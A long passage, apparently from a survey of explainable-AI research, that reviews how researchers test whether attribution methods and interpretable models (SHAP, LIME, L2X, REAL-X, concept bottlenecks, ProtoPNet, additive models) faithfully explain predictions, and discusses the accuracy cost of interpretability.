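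To check their test, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of quality they knew, so they took maps from an established method and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise, from 0% to 100%. A good test should rank maps with less noise higher. For ResNet classifiers, the table shows how well the test's ranking agrees with that order when the tester removes the highest-ranked pixels first. A value of 1 means the right order and −1 means exactly the reverse (the paper uses the opposite signs).

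| Dataset and method | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, noise almost always scored better than Grad-CAM under ROAR. So a poor ROAR score is weak evidence against an attribution. The random partial removal column shows that most of the improvement comes from removing fewer pixels, and the fine-tuning adds to it in only one of the four rows.

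The known order assumes that the original map is better than noise. Zheng and colleagues have some support for this, because every test in the table ranked the maps correctly when it removed the lowest-ranked pixels first. But the experiment didn't check whether the tests can rank Grad-CAM against SHAP, which is harder than ranking a map above noisier copies of itself. F-Fidelity also examines a fine-tuned copy of the model, so the objection about testing a different model applies here too.

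### Planted cues

A developer who suspects a shortcut such as the metal token wants to know whether an attribution would expose it. Adebayo led a 2022 study of this, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. The researchers trained networks on images with added artefacts that predicted the label, including visible marks and a blurred background. After confirming that the networks relied on these artefacts, they asked whether explanations would alert a user who did not know what to look for.

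The tested attribution methods were ineffective at detecting a network's reliance on an artefact, especially one a person can't easily see. A heat map can't display blur, for example, because it is spread throughout the background. The methods also indicated reliance on an artefact in networks that did not use it.

If researchers have confirmed that a network relies on a cue by changing the cue and watching the output, an attribution method's failure to highlight it is strong evidence against the method. Finding the cue is weaker evidence for the method if the tester already knew where to look. In the earlier experiment with a noise patch on chest X-rays, FullGrad highlighted much of the patch, but the researchers knew it was there. A user who didn't know might see the top edge highlighted and dismiss it.

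Defenders can point to the COVID-19 networks, whose saliency maps correctly highlighted the side markers. The cue was compact and visible, and the researchers were already suspicious. Heat maps may be most useful under these conditions.

Planted-cue experiments can also go wrong by using the dataset instead of the network to decide which features are correct. Suppose the brightness of a lung region is the sum of disease and exposure, and the corner of the X-ray shows the exposure alone. The best model subtracts the corner's brightness from the lung's, so an attribution that highlights the corner is faithful. A benchmark might still count the corner as a wrong feature, because by itself it carries no information about disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

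### Models whose contributions are known

In an additive model, the formula itself gives the contribution of each term. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used this to test SHAP, LIME and three other methods. They generated 2,000 random formulas, such as

$$x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+\frac{x_4}{x_1},$$

some with features that the formula never uses. They also trained additive models and additive neural networks on real data.

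When a term involves two features, there is no single correct way to split its contribution between them. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up the scores of features that share a term and compare only the totals. They measure error as the cosine distance between the true contributions and the method's, which is 0 when the two lists are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Model | SHAP error | LIME error |
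|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | additive model | 0.001 | 0.709 |
| Boston house prices | neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 |
| COMPAS | additive model | 0.000 | 0.781 |
| COMPAS | neural network | 0.001 | 0.062 |
| FICO credit data | additive model | 0.003 | 0.949 |
| FICO credit data | neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 |
| Handwritten digits | convolutional network | 0.049 | 0.253 |

SHAP was almost perfect on the tables and good on the digits. On the random formulas, every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew, though SHAP remained the best. Carmichael and Scheirer answer their title's question with a nuanced "no". They argue that we shouldn't expect a method that struggles with additive models to do well on ordinary networks, which contain more interactions.

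SHAP's success is less informative than it looks, because exact Shapley values are guaranteed to pass this test. In an additive model, a feature's exact Shapley value is its own term minus that term's average over the reference data. When features share a term, their Shapley values add up to the term minus its average. SHAP's growing error on the formulas therefore most likely comes from estimating these values from a limited sample. Because the test compares only totals, it also can't show whether SHAP divides a joint effect sensibly, and joint effects caused the trouble with the two hospital marks.

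LIME's errors call for similar caution. Its coefficients are slopes, which Carmichael and Scheirer multiply by the feature's value to get a contribution. On a curve that has levelled off, like $1-e^{-5x}$ in earlier sections, the slope near the input is tiny although the contribution is large. LIME could therefore describe the function near the input perfectly and still get the contribution badly wrong. The errors still show that LIME's scores are not reliable measures of contribution, though many people read them that way.

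One of the other methods, SHAPR, surprised Carmichael and Scheirer by doing worse than SHAP. SHAPR accounts for dependence between features when it calculates Shapley values. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of it. Knowing $x_2$ then reveals the output, so these Shapley values give each feature half the credit, while the model's formula gives $x_2$ none. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways of defining a missing feature agree only if the features are independent. SHAPR may therefore be describing what the features reveal about the output rather than which features the model uses.

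### Words that a model ignores

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) objected that additive formulas and artificial tasks may be too easy. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, they used three neural networks trained on real reviews, each for a different aspect of the reviews. One part of each network selects words from the review, and a second part predicts the rating from the selected words alone. This structure let them prove that the network ignored certain words.

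A word that the selecting part leaves out can still affect the prediction. In the researchers' example, the selecting part reads "very good" but passes on only "very", and the predicting part has learned that "very" alone means a top score. To exclude such cases, Camburu and colleagues fed the selected words back into the network by themselves and kept the review only if the network selected all of them again. The example fails this test because the selecting part chooses nothing when given only "very". They also required at least one selected word whose removal changed the prediction by more than a set threshold. A method makes an error if it ranks an ignored word above one of these clearly relevant words.

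Camburu and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and L2X, a method that learns to select a small set of important words. All three made errors, and the top-ranked word was sometimes one the network had ignored. LIME and SHAP usually did better than L2X, even though the test was designed for methods that select features, as L2X does.

An error of this kind is hard to justify for L2X but easier to justify for SHAP, as the paper itself discusses. Suppose a model returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the model returns 0.9 without using "nice". The exact Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". Even with no mistake in the calculation, the unused word "nice" ranks above "very", which the model used, because "nice" would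 have mattered if "very good" had been missing.

So a failure proves that the ranking is wrong about which words the model used for this review, but not that SHAP miscalculated. Passing wouldn't prove the ranking right, since Camburu and colleagues don't know the relative importance of the other selected words. They describe their test as necessary but not sufficient.

### When methods disagree

In practice, nobody knows the right answer, so a developer may run several methods and check whether they agree. Often they agree little. The low rank correlations between methods reported in an earlier section come from a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues. Methods tend to agree broadly but differ on the order of the features.

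Krishna and colleagues also asked data scientists what they do when explanations conflict, and found that they often use ad hoc rules of thumb. They might trust the method they know best or the explanation that matches their expectations. Relying on expectations selects for plausibility, and would have led a radiologist to reject a correct map that highlighted the metal token.

Methods can disagree without any of them having failed, since they may measure different things, as with the two hospital marks. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because methods that use the same filler can share the same mistake. A developer with two conflicting explanations would do better to work out what output each implies for an edited input, then run the model on that input.

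### Language models

Recent work on large language models mostly uses removal tests, in which the right features aren't known. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Its method beat the simpler alternative in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, on two datasets with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. These scores support the claim that deleting the words the method ranks highest disrupts the output more. The paper's conclusion that the method better captures the models' causal reasoning goes further than the scores support, because nobody knows which words were the right ones.

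Removal is also a less sensitive test for a language model than for an X-ray classifier, because the model may have memorised the facts in a document and can give much the same answer after a tester deletes the relevant sentence. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that this limited the measured effect of removal for every method on a set of biographies. When the researchers used one common measure of text similarity, methods based on shared words did better, including simple string matching. String matching compares the wording of the source and the answer without examining the model, so the higher scores reflected something other than faithfulness.

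Intervening inside the model gives a firmer standard. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's scores for 116 features of a language model with the effects of artificially strengthening or weakening each one. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding recurring patterns in a network's internal activity. The correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect was 0.256 when a linear classifier used the features and 0.279 when a small neural network did. Both correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are low enough that an engineer relying on SHAP's ranking would often pick the wrong feature.

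In the linear case, SHAP did not help predict the direction of the effect, with a correlation of −0.054 compared with 0.410 for the classifier's own weights. This is probably because SHAP in a linear model multiplies the weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so the sign flips for below-average values. Strengthening a feature has an effect in the direction of the weight, whatever its current value. The engineer wanted to know what such a change would do, but the SHAP score describes the feature's current value relative to a reference. This 2026 experiment shows the weakness that Bilodeau and colleagues identified in a current type of model.

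The experiments differ too much to show that the older failures persist at the same rate in large models, but they also give no reason to think the failures have gone away.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these experiments combines a current model, a reliance on a known feature that researchers have confirmed by intervention, and a user who doesn't know what to look for. An experiment with all three could use many fine-tuned copies of a current image classifier and of a language model. A planted cue would predict the label in the training data for half the copies and appear at random in the data for the other half. Some cues should be compact, some should come in interchangeable pairs, and some should be diffuse, such as blur or a style of writing. The researchers would confirm whether each network relies on the cue by adding and removing it in otherwise realistic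 inputs.

One group of auditors would receive attributions. A second group would get none but could run the network on edited inputs of their choice, with the same total computing budget. Both groups would name any suspicious feature and predict, before anyone checked, how much a specified edit would change the output. Their score would depend on the cues they found, their false alarms in networks that ignored the cue, and the error of their predictions.

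If direct querying exposes half the cues and attributions expose 70%, each group in the experiment would need about 90 networks with a working cue to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the auditors with attributions found more cues without raising more false alarms, that would be good evidence that the methods find the right features often enough to be worth using. If they did no better, developers should query the model directly instead of using heat maps.

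## Are the explanations built into interpretable models faithful?

Researchers have found many interpretable models whose explanations mislead readers, even though the explanation is a step in computing the prediction. Advocates of these models are right that this design leaves no second method to get the explanation wrong, unlike the methods that failed in the previous section, which compute an explanation separately from the prediction.

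### A selection that gives away the answer

The clearest cases are models that select some features and then predict from the selection alone. A selector network processes the whole input, and a predictor network receives only the features that the selector's mask keeps. For text, people call these rationale models, because the selected words serve as the reason for the prediction. L2X, which Camburu and colleagues tested, and a similar method called INVASE train the two networks together. Slightly simplified, INVASE chooses both networks to maximise

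$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid x\odot m)-\lambda\,\|m\|_0\big],$$

where $p$ is the predictor's probability for the correct label $y$. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second charges $\lambda$ for every feature the mask $m$ keeps. L2X fixes the number of features instead.

Suppose such a model has to tell cats from dogs. The selector processes the whole photograph and recognises a cat by its ears and whiskers. It then keeps only one pixel, in the top left corner for a cat and the bottom right for a dog. The predictor learns to ignore the pixel's colour and classify the photograph by the pixel's position. The model can be very accurate this way, and its predictor uses only the selected pixel. But the explanation for a cat is then a background pixel, which omits the ears and whiskers that the selector used to recognise it.

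Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training can favour this trick, which they call encoding. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty for each feature kept retains at most one feature of each input. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and ten possible labels, so the position of a single pixel can encode the label. When the label is uncertain, the mask can also encode probabilities, since even 20 features allow about a million masks.

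L2X did something very similar in practice. Allowed one pixel per image, it classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw every pixel. To check such results, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate network trained to predict the label from images with about half the pixels hidden at random. Random masks carry no information about the label, so EVAL-X can use only the visible pixels. The table compares the accuracy of each model's own predictor with that of EVAL-X on the same selections.

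| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Always guessing the most common digit would also score about 11.4%. On chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to random guessing.

Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. It trains the predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, so the predictor cannot learn the selector's code. The selector then has to keep pixels that are informative in themselves. Two radiologists compared the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, versus 3.57 for L2X. They judged whether each selection showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. This tests plausibility, so the EVAL-X scores are better evidence that L2X was encoding.

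### Leaving out the deciding feature

A selection can also contain real evidence but leave out something essential. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. Troponin is a protein that shows up in the blood when the heart is injured. If its level is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts the outcome, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin result to choose an image and then keep only the image. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so its predictions don't get worse, but a doctor who reads the explanation can't see that troponin mattered.

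Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets in which one feature determines which of two formulas generates the label. L2X kept that feature for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%, while REAL-X kept it for every input.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply a definition that covers both kinds of failure. A selection gives the reader two pieces of information, namely which features it keeps and what values they have. Let $v$ be the set of kept features and $a$ their values. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label still depends on whether the selector chose $v$ once the values are known. For those selections,

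$$p(y\mid x_v=a,\ \text{the selector chose } v)\ne p(y\mid x_v=a).$$

In the example with cats and dogs, an image with a dark pixel in the top left corner is equally likely to show either animal. If we also know that the selector chose that pixel, the image must show a cat. A selector that always keeps the same features cannot encode the label in its choice, because the choice is the same for every input.

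Puli and colleagues used this definition to show where the existing tests fail. In one example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are three fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. A selector that keeps $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, but never shows $c$, is encoding. ROAR, which deletes the selected features and retrains, gives this selector a perfect score because the remaining features contain no information about the label.

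EVAL-X does better but can still rank explanations wrongly. Its score here is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so closer to zero is better. Given only the value of $a$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.7. The encoding selector therefore scores $0.9\ln 0.7+0.1\ln 0.3$, or −0.44. A selector that always keeps $a$ scores −0.61, even though it does not encode. The best score, −0.33, goes to a selection that includes both $c$ and the relevant coin. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible score never encodes. But if the developer allows only one feature, that selection is unavailable, and an encoding one can score highest.

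Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is the information that the selector's choice adds about the label once the values are known, multiplied by a weight they set to 20. For the encoding selector, the added information is about 0.10, so the score falls to −2.48. Knowing only how common each label is gives a score of −0.69 here, and any selection that scores lower must be encoding, provided the estimates are right. They may be wrong, because STRIPE-X relies on trained networks to estimate both the label and the selector's choice from partial inputs.

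STRIPE-X flagged REAL-X, the method designed to prevent encoding. Puli and colleagues made pictures in which a colour on the left determined which of two animal photographs on the right supplied the label. When they limited REAL-X to one patch of the picture, it kept the relevant animal and omitted the colour every time. In the earlier experiments REAL-X always kept the deciding feature, but there it could keep any feature whose benefit outweighed the penalty for including it. A strict limit on the length of an explanation can encourage encoding even when the training procedure is sound.

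People can also deliberately game EVAL-X. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) used only a classifier's verdict on a film review to pick out the words in the review most typical of that verdict. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with the classifier's 92.5%. With 100 words, the two were practically equal. EVAL-X can reasonably predict well from these words because they are real evidence about the review. But the classifier may not have used them, and EVAL-X never examines the classifier. Puli and colleagues recommend using the model's own outputs as the labels when the aim is to explain the model rather than the data. That helps, though typical words would still predict those outputs well.

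### Concept scores with hidden content

A concept bottleneck model predicts from scores for named concepts, such as "fluid around the lung". *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows that when these scores can take any value between 0 and 1, their exact values also encode information beyond the named concepts, which researchers call leakage.

A hypothetical model has a single concept, fluid, and its last step computes the log-odds of pneumonia as $50\times(\text{score}-0.9)$. The first network has learned to give X-rays with fluid a score of 0.99 if they come from Mount Sinai and 0.81 if they come from NIH. The predicted probabilities of pneumonia are 0.989 and 0.011, respectively. A radiologist who reads the explanations for one such X-ray from each source finds a high fluid score in both and can't tell why the predictions are opposite.

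Leakage also makes a doctor's corrections to the concept scores unreliable. If the radiologist confirms the fluid in the NIH X-ray and raises its score from 0.81 to 1, the probability jumps to 0.993. The radiologist is only agreeing with the model about the fluid, but the correction also overwrites the information about the hospital. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says that leakage harms both interpretability and the ability to intervene.

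One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the last step, which would give both patients in the example the same prediction. But rounding also discards legitimate doubt about whether there is fluid, and a model with dozens of concepts could still pass on extra information by getting a few of them wrong in ways that help the final prediction. Concept embedding models instead replace each score with a list of numbers, which improves accuracy but lets the network carry more information unrelated to the concept.

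Leakage is harder to measure than to describe. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure based on information theory and find that it tracks leakage in synthetic data, although its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two published measures, concept-task leakage and interconcept leakage, to four designs. Concept-task leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the concept's true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

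| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM (probabilistic concepts) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM (energy-based) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The concept embedding model leaked nearly twice as much as the standard one, as critics had predicted, but each figure comes from a single training run. The ECBM looks almost perfect because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so there is little reason for information to leak into them. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if changing the concepts changes the prediction.

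Developers can also accept that no list of concepts is complete and add a separate channel for everything the list misses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* traces this idea to earlier concept models for generating data, in which a training penalty keeps the unnamed channel at right angles to the named concepts. Guide Labs reports that the named and unnamed parts separate more cleanly as its language models get larger. Showing what the list misses is better than hiding it, but directions at right angles can still have correlated scores across inputs, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that a concept carries only the information its name suggests.

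### Prototypes, curves and graphs

*This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) found that similarity as measured by ProtoPNet, the bird classifier from an earlier section, can differ greatly from similarity as judged by a person. Specially designed noise could disrupt the network's matches, and even ordinary JPEG compression artifacts were enough to produce matches that made no sense to a human viewer. ProtoPNet's score of 6.499 for the match between a woodpecker's head and a head in a training photograph therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the two heads look alike, though a user will naturally read it that way.

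If the small constant $\epsilon$ in the score formula is 0.0001, a score of 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014, and the wing's score of 4.392 to about 0.0124. An increase of 0.011 in squared distance, spread over at least 128 numbers, is therefore enough to cut the higher score by about a third. The user cannot tell which changes to a photograph would cause such a drop.

Additive models have no hidden network, and anyone can check their sums, but several different models may fit the same data equally well. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy Are GAMs?* (Chang et al., 2021) trained additive models with a range of algorithms and found that equally accurate ones could have different or even contradictory curves. Suppose two blood measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the training data. One model uses $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, while another uses $3x_1-2x_2$. Both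 make the same prediction for every training patient, but a doctor reading the second would conclude that a high $x_2$ protects people.

Each set of curves is still faithful, because it describes its own model exactly. For a new patient with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the models output 1 and 3, as their curves imply. The doctor's mistake is to treat a fact about the model as a fact about blood, which Oh and Jin warned against.

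A model that includes terms for pairs of features can break down the same prediction in more than one way. Suppose a patient's age contributes +1.2 and the pair of age and temperature contributes +0.3. The developer can subtract 0.5 from the age curve at that age and add 0.5 to the pair's table at the same age for every temperature. The contributions become +0.7 and +0.8, and no prediction changes. Both breakdowns are exact, so the developer has to state a rule for choosing between them.

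Graph networks, which process molecules and other graphs, have a problem closer to encoding. Each layer updates an atom's numbers using the atoms bonded to it, so after two layers they depend on atoms up to two bonds away. A self-explaining graph network selects part of the molecule as its explanation and predicts from that part. If it uses the updated numbers of the selected atoms, the prediction can depend on atoms that the explanation leaves out.

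Azzolin and colleagues (2025) studied how to measure faithfulness in such networks, and Shanklin and colleagues cite their conclusion that faithfulness may not be "a sensible design goal" for graph networks. The underlying theorem applies only to ordinary graph networks that give different outputs to different inputs, where an explanation must include everything to be perfectly faithful. Azzolin and colleagues say that it does not apply to self-explaining networks, whose faithfulness depends on details of the design, such as whether the final step can use anything outside the selection. They also advise choosing the measure to suit the task.

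### B-cos networks and the removal test

In a B-cos network, the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to the output. Bhalla and colleagues compared these networks with their own method, DiET, which retrains a black box to tolerate filler. On Hard MNIST, where the true signal is the large digit, the B-cos attributions had an overlap of 0.465 with the signal and DiET's had 0.461. The overlap varied by 0.07 to 0.08 from image to image, so the two methods tied. The researchers could not compare them on the chest X-rays because they could not get a B-cos network to converge on those images.

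In the removal test, the researchers covered the least important pixels first and measured how well each network still classified the images. This time the DiET network did significantly better, which is why they called B-cos networks "not verifiable".

Whether this makes the B-cos attributions unfaithful depends on which claim they are used to support. Arithmetic confirms that the terms add up to the output, and a removal test is irrelevant to that claim. A removal test does directly check whether the network would give much the same answer without the low-scoring pixels, and there the B-cos attributions did worse than DiET's. This follows Shanklin and colleagues' argument that a measure must match the claim it tests. A developer can justify presenting a B-cos map as an exact breakdown of the output, but many users will take the map to show which pixels the network could do without.

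The comparison is uneven even for that second claim, because DiET had trained its network to handle flat-coloured filler and the B-cos network had no such training. The B-cos network's accuracy may have fallen because the attributions highlighted the wrong pixels, or because flat patches disrupt the network whichever pixels they cover.

Bhalla and colleagues could have told these two possibilities apart by covering everything except the known signal, as they did for other networks, but they report no such result for B-cos. If covering only true background changes a B-cos network's output a lot, the removal test is weak evidence about its attributions. If the output barely changes, the attributions are probably at fault. Fine-tuning the B-cos network on images with filler and repeating the comparison would also help, since its contributions would still add up exactly.

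### What the failures show about interpretable models

Those who favour interpretable models can reply that most of these failures come from black boxes inside the models. The selector in L2X, the first network in a concept bottleneck and the layers beneath ProtoPNet's prototypes are all ordinary deep networks. By Rudin and colleagues' standard, models with such parts are only partly interpretable. A short rule list has no such parts, so anyone can read the rule that rejected a loan application and see that nothing else affected the decision.

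The reply is convincing for small models trained on tabular data. It is less useful for images and text, where partly interpretable models are the main alternative to a black box. Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, presented ProtoPNet as a network whose explanations are its actual reasoning, and people who rely on that description could be misled by a prototype match.

Guide Labs argues instead that explanations become reliable when training makes them so. On this view, post hoc methods fall short because nobody trained the model to make the explanation a valid way to understand its computation. Past work on encoding partly supports this, since REAL-X's training removed the crudest codes. But training for one property may leave another unprotected, because REAL-X could still omit the deciding feature under a tight limit.

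Much of the dispute comes from using "faithful" for three different properties: that an explanation is part of the model's computation, that it is complete, and that people read it correctly. The single-pixel explanation for the cat has only the first. The curves of an additive model have the first two, though a doctor may still misread them. The ECBM's explanations are not part of its computation, whatever its leakage score.

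An engineer can usually establish that an explanation is part of the computation by inspecting the code. It is also easy to change the explanation directly and see whether the prediction changes too. Setting the fluid score to 0 in a concept model should change the diagnosis, and moving the kept pixel from one corner to the other should change the prediction from cat to dog.

To test completeness, the tester does the opposite, keeping the explanation's content fixed and changing everything else. For example, the tester could keep the top left pixel of the cat photograph and replace the cat with a dog. If the model's answer changes, the pixel was not the whole reason for it. For a concept model, radiologists could match X-rays from two hospitals so that each pair has the same true concepts. If the concept scores still predict the hospital better than chance, they contain information beyond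 the concepts they are named for, and the tester can then check whether the model's predictions use it.

The developer shouldn't know in advance how the inputs will be altered. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a sentiment classifier in a program that detects the altered inputs used in removal tests and changes the output only for them. This raised the comprehensiveness of one set of explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's performance on ordinary reviews. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. A company that builds both the model and its explanation could easily do this.

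Only an experiment with people can show whether they read an explanation correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in later work, which Shanklin and colleagues cite, that an explanation should be faithful to the causal chain that people attribute to it. People who see one highlighted pixel assume that it led to the answer, when the pixel was actually chosen based on the answer. Researchers could show users a prototype match or a concept score, ask them to predict what the model will do after a specified change to the image, such as compression or a new background, and then run the model. A control group would make the same predictions from only the image and the model's answer. If the users who saw the explanation predicted no better than the control group, the explanation would not have helped them predict the model's behavior, even if every number in it was correct.

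## What interpretability costs in accuracy

A hospital that accepts the arguments for interpretable models might still reject one that misses more cases of pneumonia than a black box does. Rudin thinks interpretable models usually don't have to be less accurate, though many developers assume they do. Good evidence supports Rudin's view for tabular data. The evidence for images and language is harder to interpret because comparisons often change several things at once.

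### When a simple model has to lose

Let $F$ be a class of models and $G$ a smaller class inside it, such as the additive models. If $\hat L$ is a model's error on the training data, then

$$\min_{f\in F}\hat L(f)\;\le\;\min_{g\in G}\hat L(g),$$

because every model in $G$ is also available in $F$. Restricting the class therefore never improves the fit to the training data, but it can improve predictions for new patients. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations. A model that can give each combination its own prediction has hardly anything to go on after 10,000 patients, since it has seen at most 1% of the combinations. An additive model has only 21 numbers to estimate. If the true risk is close to additive, it will probably do better.

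If the truth is far from additive, no amount of data helps. Take two fair coin tosses, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and let the label be "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this the exclusive-or. An additive model computes a score $s(x_1,x_2)=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. To be right every time, it would need positive scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not for (0, 0) and (1, 1). That is impossible, because

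$$s(1,0)+s(0,1)=s(0,0)+s(1,1).$$

Suppose a model scores two binary features as $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$ and predicts 1 when the score is positive. To compute XOR, it would need positive scores for (0,1) and (1,0) but not for (0,0) or (1,1). This is impossible because the scores in each pair add up to the same total, $f_1(0)+f_1(1)+f_2(0)+f_2(1)$. The model must therefore get at least one of the four cases wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 75% when the cases are equally likely. The score $x_1+x_2-0.5$ achieves 75%, and adding the pairwise term $-2x_1x_2$ raises the accuracy to 100%.

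In practice the additive model would do worse than 75%. Developers usually fit probabilities, and neither toss alone carries any information about the label, so the best-fitting additive model always gives "yes" a probability of one half.

A four-leaf decision tree also solves the exclusive-or and is easy to read, so the 25-point loss comes from additivity rather than from interpretability in general. If the label is "yes" when an odd number of three tosses are 1, even a model with every pairwise term can't exceed 87.5% accuracy without a three-way term.

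Label noise reduces the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model. If 40% of the labels in the two-toss example are reversed at random, even a perfect model agrees with only 60% of them. The best additive model agrees with 60% in three of the four cases and 40% in the other, which averages 55%, so the gap between the two models falls from 25 percentage points to 5.

### Why a simple model is often good enough

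Rudin and colleagues call it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) offers an explanation. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name "Rashomon" from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways, and applied it to datasets that many different models describe about equally well.

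The Rashomon set contains every model in a class $F$ whose training error is within $\theta$ of the best model's:

$$\hat R(F,\theta)=\{f\in F:\ \hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\},$$

where $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class. If the set is large, it is reasonable to expect that some of its members are sparse, or have whatever other property a developer wants.

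In the example of the two coin tosses, there are 16 possible rules for answering "yes" or "no" to the four combinations. Without noise, only the exclusive-or comes within 5 points of the best accuracy, so the ratio is 1/16. When noise flips 40% of the labels at random, a rule that differs from the exclusive-or on one combination loses only 5 points. Four rules, all additive, differ in this way, so the ratio rises to 5/16.

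In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that noisier datasets generally lead to larger Rashomon ratios, partly because of how practitioners train models on them. They report that the ratios are often large for tabular data in criminal justice, healthcare, lending and education. This fits Rudin's experience, since she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. For example, whether someone will be arrested again depends on many things that court records don't contain, so a complicated model can gain little accuracy over a simple one.

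The argument makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr's proof that one exists requires assumptions about how closely the simple class approximates the larger one, and additive models don't meet those assumptions for the noiseless exclusive-or. The size of the set also depends on how much weight the analyst gives to each kind of model, and even a large set could contain no simple models.

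They advise running several standard algorithms before searching for an interpretable model, because finding the best sparse model can be extremely slow. If the algorithms all perform similarly without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large and the search worthwhile. But similar scores don't guarantee that a given interpretable model will match them. On the noiseless exclusive-or, a neural network and a large boosted ensemble could both reach 100%, while an additive model would reach at most 75%.

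A large Rashomon set also helps explain why equally accurate models can contradict each other, as the additive models in the previous section did. In the noisy example, the model with score $x_1+x_2-0.5$ predicts "yes" unless both tosses are 0, and the model with score $1.5-x_1-x_2$ predicts "yes" unless both are 1. Both models are 55% accurate, but a 1 always counts towards "yes" in the first and against it in the second. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites research in which trained models with nearly identical accuracy gave attributions of opposite sign to the same feature.

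Anyone who can choose an interpretable model without losing accuracy can also choose the explanation. A lender, for instance, could pick the model whose reasons look best. Guide Labs responds by setting the list of concepts and the meaning of "missing" before training, so that explanations from every training run use the same terms, though the scores for those terms can still differ between runs.

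### Tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular benchmark datasets. They tuned both groups extensively and cross-validated them, for a total of 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

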